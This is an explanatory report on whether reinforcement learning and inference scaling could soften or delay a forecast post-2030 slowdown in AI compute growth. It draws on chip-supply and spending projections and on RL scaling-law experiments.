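# Whether Reinforcement Learning and Inference Scaling Soften a Post-2030 Slowdown in AI Progress

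## The predicted slowdown and the question it raises

AI systems have become more capable mainly because developers have trained them with more computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. Several forecasters expect compute to start growing much more slowly sometime between 2028 and 2032, when chip factories, power supply and budgets can no longer multiply at the present pace. They argue that if this happens before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year will fall.

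For years developers put most of their training compute into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Since 2024 they have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. They also let finished models think for longer before answering, which takes more inference (running a trained model). If these newer methods kept adding capability after pretraining budgets levelled off, the predicted slowdown might be smaller or come later, or it might not change.

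### The argument for a slowdown

Benjamin Todd sets out the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and Todd updated in October 2026. (His definition of AGI is slightly more demanding, since it requires AI to beat humans at almost all cognitive tasks.) He asks how long the two inputs to AI progress, compute and the people who improve algorithms, can each keep growing. The world's AI compute now roughly triples every year, partly because AI has been taking a larger share of the most advanced chip production. Once AI chips fill most of that capacity, further growth has to wait for new factories.

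Talent is also likely to run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled in size over the same years. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady pace of algorithmic progress needs a workforce that keeps doubling, perhaps every one to three years. Todd thinks there is enough talent to support this until the end of the decade, but probably not far into the 2030s. The shortages of talent and compute would also compound, because researchers need compute for their experiments. He roughly estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in both compute and the workforce slowed sharply.

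AI could prevent this slowdown by earning enough revenue to pay for each new round of training before the cost becomes prohibitive, or by doing enough of the research to make up for the shortage of human researchers. Todd puts the "moment of truth" at around 2028–2032, when either AI will be sustaining its own progress or progress will gradually slow and the yearly chance of AGI will drop.

Other forecasters had reached similar views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024) that the 2020s are a period of one-time gains. Spending can jump from millions of dollars to a noticeable fraction of GDP, but afterwards it can grow only about as fast as GDP. Engineers can likewise specialise chips for AI only once. After these gains, he expected a "slow slog". Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reached much the same conclusion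 from the cost of training systems. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* bases its forecast on the years it takes to build very large data centres and chip factories.

One commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that progress trails compute, because teams need time to learn how to use bigger clusters and can get more out of the ones they have. The commenter guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, slower progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032.

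### How compute becomes capability

In pretraining, developers feed a neural network trillions of pieces of data, mostly text. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, or parameters, to make the next prediction a little better. More compute allows more parameters and more data.

Researchers have found that the results improve in a regular way, which they call a scaling law: each tenfold increase in compute brings about the same gain. As a formula,

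capability ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the gain per tenfold increase, or order of magnitude. It is a regularity in data and no law of nature. In its strict form it describes pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and the step from loss to scores on useful tasks is looser.

Because of this logarithmic relationship, forecasters care more about how fast compute grows than how much there is. If training compute quadruples every year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. If it grows by 50% a year, roughly what Todd thinks chip supply might allow from 2029, growing tenfold takes nearly six years. Developers would still build the largest training systems in history every year, but each year's gain would be less than a third of what it had been.

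Better algorithms achieve more with the same chips. Todd estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while algorithmic improvements have made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. On these figures, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has grown about twelvefold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude.

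### Why the yearly probability would fall

The yearly AGI probability is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. A short example shows how it works:

- At 10% a year, the chance of AGI within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.
- If the yearly figure then drops to 3.5%, the next five years add only about 10 percentage points.

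Aschenbrenner argues that because people are uncertain how much effective compute AGI needs, they should spread their probability over orders of magnitude of compute rather than calendar years. The yearly probability of AGI therefore drops when effective compute grows more slowly. Suppose each order of magnitude has a 10% chance of being enough. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the yearly probability is 10%. Slowing that growth to one order of magnitude every three years lowers it to about 3.5%, as in the example.

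Tom Davidson's framework for the foundation Open Philanthropy treats the history of AI as a series of failed trials, any of which might have produced AGI. The forecaster can define a trial as a year, a researcher-year or an amount of compute, and whether the drop appears depends on that choice. In the simple version that Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains, each calendar year is one trial with a constant chance of success, so a compute slowdown makes no difference. Someone who thinks AGI depends on an idea that could occur to anybody at any time will tend to count years, while someone who thinks ideas come from running many large experiments will count compute. Davidson also starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) probability of success after n straight failures, so repeated failure lowers the estimate even while the inputs keep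 growing.

### Reinforcement learning and its catch-up

Todd observes that whenever one source of progress has seemed about to run out, another has taken over. For example, RL for reasoning took off in 2024, when many people thought AI progress had stalled. He expects at least one more new source by 2030. But he bases that expectation on growth in compute and research talent, which he also expects to slow.

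The form of RL that became widely used is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a math problem or a program that has to pass tests. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. If the answer is correct, the developers adjust the model to make that kind of reasoning more likely, and they repeat this over many problems. Earlier RL relied on human raters to pick the more helpful of several replies, which is slower and rewards the model for pleasing people. RLVR also eases the shortage of training text, because the model generates its own material.

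By Todd's figure, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, spent only about $1 million worth of compute on RL for its R1 model, so there was room to multiply the spending many times over without building new data centres. This growth is a one-off catch-up. RL compute equals total training compute times the share that goes to RL. If the share rises from 1% to 50%, RL compute grows fiftyfold on top of any growth in the total. After that, the share can at most double. Todd writes that RL is already the majority of training compute and will now grow in line with the total.

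In 2025 Nesov raised a separate doubt, that RLVR might mostly bring out abilities the model already has from pretraining. In that case the pretrained model sets a ceiling, and RL would stall along with pretraining. RL might instead create new abilities, as it did in AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that reached superhuman strength through RL without human examples. RLVR also needs results that a computer can check, but much professional work runs over months, depends on context and has no answer key. Todd regards slow progress on such work as the strongest case against AGI by 2030.

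### Three things called "inference scaling"

Developers pay for training once, in advance, and hope to earn the money back, while customers pay for inference as they use it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats inference mostly as a cost, since a developer cannot spread it over more users as it can with training. But because each extra task brings in its own payment, there is also hope that inference might outlast the slowdown. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the optimistic view in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), writing that "revenue funds the next wave of compute". Whether the hope is sound depends on which kind of inference grows.

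Total inference can rise because more people use AI, without any task getting more compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* models this simply as f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where T is training compute, I is inference compute and f is output. Doubling I doubles the output, such as the number of lines of code of a given quality, but that quality depends only on T. User growth brings in revenue and spreads existing capability, but it does not by itself bring AGI closer.

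**More compute per task** can mean that a model reasons for longer, tries a problem many times and takes the most common answer, or splits the work among many agents. In an extreme case, OpenAI said that its models produced over 100 billion tokens (word fragments) while solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. This raises what AI can do for whoever pays for the compute. But the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if each task needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might then cost more than human workers, and customers would have little reason to buy them in bulk.

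AI labs also use inference to generate training data, produce the attempts that RL scores, and do research. Ord illustrates one version, iterated distillation and amplification, with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network started with no knowledge of the game. A search procedure called the network thousands of times per move, which made it play much better than it could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate its own play with search, added search to the improved network, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about professional level. Ord is unsure whether language models can improve the same way, since the process might plateau early or work only in mathematics and coding.

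Of the three, this last use seems most likely to raise capability permanently. Customers don't pay for it by the task, so the laboratory has to fund it from its own budget, as it does pretraining. The hope therefore also depends on customers' payments leaving a surplus that the laboratory can spend on chips, which is harder if chips are scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. A developer facing such a shortage has to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

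### Softened, delayed or little changed

There are three possible answers, which differ mostly in timing. The percentages below continue the earlier example. They illustrate the shapes and are not forecasts.

| Yearly AGI probability | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without RL and inference scaling | 10% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Softened drop | 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Delayed drop | 10% | 10% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
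| Little changed | 10% | 4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A softened drop means that the yearly probability settles at a higher level. A temporary catch-up cannot do this, so something has to change the long-run rate. Each tenfold increase in RL or inference might continue to add more capability than a tenfold increase in pretraining did (a larger b in the formula). Customers' payments might keep increasing the supply of chips beyond what it would otherwise have been. Or models might do enough research to make up for the missing growth in human researchers. In each case, the gains also have to extend to the messy, long-running work that AGI includes.

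The drop is delayed if some catch-up is still under way when pretraining budgets level off. In the example, two more years at a 10% yearly chance of AGI instead of 3.5% raise the chance of AGI within seven years from 45% to 52%. But the yearly chance then falls just as far, and an observer in 2031 who saw progress holding up could easily mistake a delay for a lasting change.

Little would change if the catch-up finished before the slowdown began, which is plausible because RL already takes up a large share of training. Little would also change if RL only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, or if most of the new inference goes to serving more users.

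No single kind of evidence settles the matter. Projections of chip supply and spending indicate how fast total compute can grow, regardless of how much it improves models. In controlled experiments, researchers vary only RL compute, so they can measure the gain per tenfold increase and see whether it levels off, but they use far less compute than the leading laboratories. Released models are trained at the relevant scale, but developers change many things at once and seldom publish how much compute went to each part of training. Inference tests can isolate the effect of thinking time on a single model, but they usually use tasks with checkable answers.

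Company accounts help show whether inference revenue leaves a surplus to buy more chips. Laboratories' internal records cover pretraining and the speed of research, on which outsiders have little data, but the laboratories choose what to publish. Forecasting models turn assumptions about all of these into yearly probabilities, and are most useful for showing which assumption the answer depends on.

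## Projections of chip supply and spending after 2028

Forecasters can estimate future AI compute from how much developers will be able to spend or from how many chips factories will be able to make. Both methods give similar growth rates for the 2030s. However, a shortage of investment would limit inference less than a shortage of chips, because customers' payments can make up for missing investment more easily than for missing chips.

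### If spending stops rising

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the systems that developers build to train their largest models. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, which was under construction for OpenAI when Nesov wrote, would hold 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. It would have about 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system, which is growth of 3.55x a year.

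About two thirds of this growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from higher spending. The largest systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated Abilene's cost at $22–28 billion, so costs were rising 2.35x a year. The amount of compute a dollar buys also grows about 1.4x a year. On this trend, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov calls borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and Nesov doubts that anyone would pay for it unless AI had become much more capable by then.

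Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 (3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000). If spending then stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.4x a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until about 2050. Completely flat spending is a severe assumption, but even if spending grew by 10% a year, the increase would take about 18 years.

Pretraining would also run short of text. Nesov calculates that a model trained on the $140 billion system might ideally learn from 1,400 trillion tokens if, as is now common, it used only a small part of its parameters for each token. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contains about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Developers can repeat text, with diminishing returns, but the second 2,000-fold increase would probably do less for pretraining than the first. That gives them a reason to put more of their compute into RL.

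### If each expansion takes longer

Epoch AI assumes that spending can keep rising, but that each expansion takes longer than the last. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars before seeing what the previous round earned, so these lead times run one after another.

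In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace a laboratory would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035. On that later schedule, spending would grow by an average of about 1.5x a year. If chips kept improving by 1.4x a year, compute would grow about 2.1x a year, a much milder slowdown than Nesov projects.

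Epoch AI thinks the effect could plausibly be half as large. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. The model also describes a laboratory's total compute, and a single training run could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two by taking a larger share of it.

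### If lithography machines run short

The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on chips. Todd estimates for 80,000 Hours that even if ASML made as many of these machines as it could, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. Chips also become about 30% more efficient each year, so compute would grow by about 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

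Until then, AI chips can keep displacing other products, mainly phone processors. But Todd estimates that they already take up around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the leading AI chips, so their share can double only once more.

Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, worked through the arithmetic of chip supply in a March 2026 interview. The scarce machines are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which cost $300–400 million each.

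1. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's new Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. Each of these goes through an EUV tool about 20 times. With the memory and other chips, the total comes to roughly 2 million passes.
2. A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or nearly 600,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about 3.5 tools.
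3. Chipmakers have 250–300 tools. ASML makes about 70 a year and might reach slightly more than 100 by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700.
4. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if no tools made chips for anything else.

Adding 100 tools a year to a stock of 700 increases it by 14%. Patel leaves out improvements in the tools' speed, which could bring growth in chip output closer to Todd's 20%.

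Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that growth in world AI compute will fall from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of EUV constraints. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which leaves out gains in computing power per watt. If those gains stay near 30% a year, computing power would still grow about 1.6x a year in 2031. The forecast's agreement with Todd's is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on Patel and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

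The following table converts these rates into the time needed for a tenfold increase, which is 1 / log₁₀(yearly growth).

| | Growth per year | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training systems, 2022–2026 | 3.55x | 1.8 |
| World AI compute today | 3x | 2.1 |
| One laboratory's compute with longer lead times | about 2.1x | 3.1 |
| World AI compute if lithography runs short | about 1.5x | 5.7 |
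| Training systems if spending stops rising | 1.4x | 6.8 |

### Limits on money and limits on chips

The last two rows are close together, but they describe different limits. Nesov's limit is how much money a developer will risk on one training system before it earns anything. That money has to cover both pretraining and RL, so moving compute between them doesn't get around the limit. Inference can grow beyond that limit because customers pay for it. If spending on training levelled off while customers kept buying, companies could keep building data centres for inference, and models could use more compute on each task.

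A shortage of chips, memory or power would affect inference too. If the world's supply grew by 1.5x a year, total use could grow no faster.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a single training run at a leading laboratory uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. Developers could therefore make RL runs many times larger at first by taking chips from other work. This would be another one-off catch-up, so it could only delay the drop in the yearly probability of AGI.

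Chip supply might restrict inference less than these growth rates suggest, because the rates count only raw compute. Running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when memory and data transfer are included, compared with 2.6x for raw compute. RL should benefit as well, since the model has to produce many long attempts during training. But the figure covers a single year, when chip designers were adapting their products to a new kind of work, and much of that gain may be available only once.

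### Which limit comes first

In 2026 chips seem to be the tighter limit. The price of renting them rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

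Memory and packaging have been the scarcest parts so far. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, and of the advanced packaging that joins the two, but only about 12% of the advanced logic production that makes the processors themselves. Patel regards packaging as relatively simple to expand. Memory is harder, because making it also requires EUV tools, and a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about three times as many memory wafers as advanced logic wafers. Patel also thinks that almost no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs.

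The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with Todd's estimate that AI uses about half of the most advanced capacity, though Todd's figure is more recent and may cover a narrower class of chips. The difference affects when AI would use all of that capacity. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing about 2.5x a year. Some of that growth comes from better chips, so AI's use of wafers roughly doubles each year. At that rate, a share of 12% in 2025 would reach 100% around 2028, while a share of 50% in late 2026 would reach it around late 2027.

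Power may be easier to expand than chip production. Patel says that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. Todd estimates that AI chips could use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would bring that to 40% or more. Supplying that much power would require a huge construction programme, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could pay two or three times as much for it.

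Energy forecasters expect much less growth. *Chart of the month* (2026), by the Norwegian energy consultancy DNV, projects that AI will use 3% of the world's electricity by 2040. Europe 2031 expects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, and running all of it constantly would take roughly a tenth of the electricity the world generates today. The two projections can't both be right, and if DNV's is closer, either power or demand will limit AI well before lithography does.

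The industry could also run out of money before it reaches the lithography limit. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so using all 200 gigawatts of yearly chip output would cost $10 trillion a year, and using half would cost $5 trillion. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. If total spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $5 trillion around 2029, which fits Patel's view that ASML becomes the main constraint in 2028 or 2029. But capital spending already takes up most of these companies' operating profits. If investors lost confidence before 2029, the industry would not reach the lithography limit.

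If investors lost confidence in AI, inference wouldn't necessarily benefit from the spare chips. Investors would probably lose confidence because customers were buying less AI than investors had hoped, so the chips would be spare mainly because few people wanted to pay for them. Inference can make up for a limit on training money only if customers keep buying while investors refuse to fund much larger training runs.

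### How far the limits could shift

Commenters on *Slowdown After 2028* objected that Nesov had overlooked chipmakers' profits. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so competition could make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that avoidable margins are at most about 60% of a system's total cost, so removing them would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years. A price drop soon would also speed up growth before 2030, making the later slowdown look sharper.

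One commenter preferred to count chips instead of dollars, and expected production to grow by 1.3x a year and hardware to improve by 1.2x. This gives the same 1.56x as Todd's calculation, with the two factors swapped. Todd warns that chips cannot keep improving at their recent pace without ever more people working on them. If spending levelled off, the yearly hardware improvement of 1.3x or 1.4x assumed in these forecasts might fall too.

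AI revenue could pay for more factories. Todd points out that TSMC invested only about $150 billion over five years, a small sum beside the trillions that AI might earn. TSMC has already begun to spend faster. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that it planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026 alone. ASML had announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2028 and is now looking for ways to exceed that. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that, according to JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief, the company was studying how to make more than 110 EUV tools that year. Patel had expected only slightly more than 100 by 2030.

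Patel replies that money takes years to move down the supply chain. The German optics company Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand specialists making the mirrors for EUV tools, and ASML, which builds the tools, depends on thousands of other suppliers. Many of these suppliers don't expect AI demand to last, so they build less than their customers ask for.

Even a large expansion in tool production would not restore today's growth in compute. If ASML made 200 tools in 2030, twice Patel's estimate, and added them to a stock of 700, the stock would grow by 29%. With chips also improving by 30%, compute would grow about 1.7x a year. A tenfold increase would then take four and a half years, which is shorter than Todd's 5.7 years but more than twice as long as it takes now.

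Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that present trends can last until the end of the decade. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, and Epoch AI sees no compelling reason for this to stop before 2030 if investors keep paying. It also expects training and inference to grow together, because a better model needs less inference to do the same work. But total installed capacity was growing only 2.3x a year. A training run that starts at 2.5% of capacity and grows 4–5x a year would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years, or shortly after 2030. Epoch AI's argument is therefore compatible with a slowdown in the early 2030s.

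The leading companies have a similar temporary advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, growing 4x a year would mean more than doubling the world's capital spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Progress would continue after 2029, because chips last several years and even flat spending keeps adding to the stock.

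There are few signs of a new slowdown yet. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowing could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Spending is also still rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

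In a comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the estimate cited earlier that a compute slowdown by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. He guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its former rate. Steady progress in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that RL and inference had softened the slowdown, since this lag could also explain it.

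## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

If chip supply holds compute growth to about 1.5x a year in the 2030s, a tenfold increase in RL compute will take almost six years. Controlled experiments give some indication of how much each tenfold increase would still improve performance.

### One training step

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, or a close variant. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started from a version in which each step works roughly like this:

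1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 math problems. It can write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt before giving its solution.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, for example 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives the attempt's "advantage". If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
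4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the others less likely. It also limits how far one update can move the model.

The updated model then attempts the next batch. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. It therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before RL can make it solve that problem often. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success.

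### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, who worked at Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on finding out how RL scales. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 math problems and tested it on another 1,000 from the same collection. The scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

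R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of attempts that the model gets right after RL compute C.
- R₀ is its score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

If R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the score is 0.40 at C_mid, 0.56 at ten times that compute and 0.60 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the second only about 3. All further increases together would add less than half a point.

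Some technical choices raised the ceiling, A. Khatri and colleagues increased it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, where small mismatches between the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them had been distorting the updates. A better loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes, also raised it substantially. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also had a higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's RL compute.

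Other choices mainly changed B or C_mid, and so the speed. These include how the chips share the work, how the algorithm averages the loss over attempts and how it scales the advantages. Khatri and colleagues also put the choice and order of problems in this group, although dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in a separate test. After they combined the best options into one recipe, ScaleRL, undoing any one of them affected the speed more than the ceiling.

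The ceiling is therefore specific to a model, set of problems and training method. Developers who reach it can look for a better method, but that takes researchers, one of the inputs that Todd expects to run short.

### Curves without a ceiling

Other researchers have fitted curves that never level off below a perfect score. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained the Qwen2.5 family of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 math problems. They found a power law:

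log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting point. The learning efficiency k(N) determines how fast errors shrink. With k = 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors.

Larger pretrained models had a higher k, meaning that RL was more efficient, but the gains shrank with size and flattened above 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues fitted this pattern with a formula that has an upper limit: k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N). The same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

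A third option is the log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. It has the same form as the pretraining formula given earlier:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compares this law with the S-shaped curve. It proves that, in a simplified model of RL, both are good approximations over a limited range of compute, so a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other. The table below extends the earlier example, with all three curves starting from the same score and slope at C_mid.

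| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve with a ceiling | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Power law | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Log-linear law | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The curves are practically identical at twice the compute, which is about as far as anyone has tested them on language models. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. For Scout, they extrapolated about 2.8 times, from 16,000 hours to 45,000. Ceilings differed by about 0.02 between repeated runs, which is more than the gap between the curves at that distance.

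Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, then continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions were accurate in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning, where scores were noisier. A run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the training set, using the same base model, the average score levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

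The difference matters a great deal over a decade. If RL compute grows 1.5x a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 11 years. Under the log-linear law in the example, the model would keep improving by about 4 points a year, which is still a slowdown from the 14 points a year it would gain if compute grew fourfold annually. Under the S-shaped curve, a laboratory that had already reached ten times C_mid would gain less than 4 more points in total, however much compute it added. In that case, RL could only delay the drop in the yearly probability of AGI, unless developers kept finding ways to raise the ceiling.

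Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure performance. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the log-linear law must eventually fail on any fixed test, even if the model would keep improving at harder problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using Elo ratings, which have no maximum. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained small networks from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and compared their scores as if the networks had played each other. Each tenfold increase in compute added 220–240 Elo points, enough on the usual scale to win about four in five games against a network trained with a tenth of the compute.

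Zheng and colleagues tested their predictions with ten times the compute, then used them to plan a run with a hundred times the compute. That run set a record on the game Craftax. This is a far longer extrapolation than anyone has managed with language models. But the game provides unlimited practice with automatic scoring, and these networks had no pretraining that could limit them. The researchers also found that smaller networks were sometimes the better choice as compute grew, and they doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

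### Whether RL creates ability or draws it out

A rising score can mean that a model has learned something new or that it more reliably does what it could already do. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model (one that has had only pretraining) solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after RL it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 1% to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it can now solve only one, while the base model would almost certainly solve both.

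In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems than their base models when allowed only a few attempts per problem (a small k), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. The base models also assigned high probability to the RL models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have generated those solutions too. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create it. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

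One objection is that base models can reach correct answers by guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. By this measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. Another AI model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

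Guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 math problems that their base model rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Better evidence that RL can create ability comes from artificial tasks where researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then used RL to train it on problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded its output limit. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL-trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

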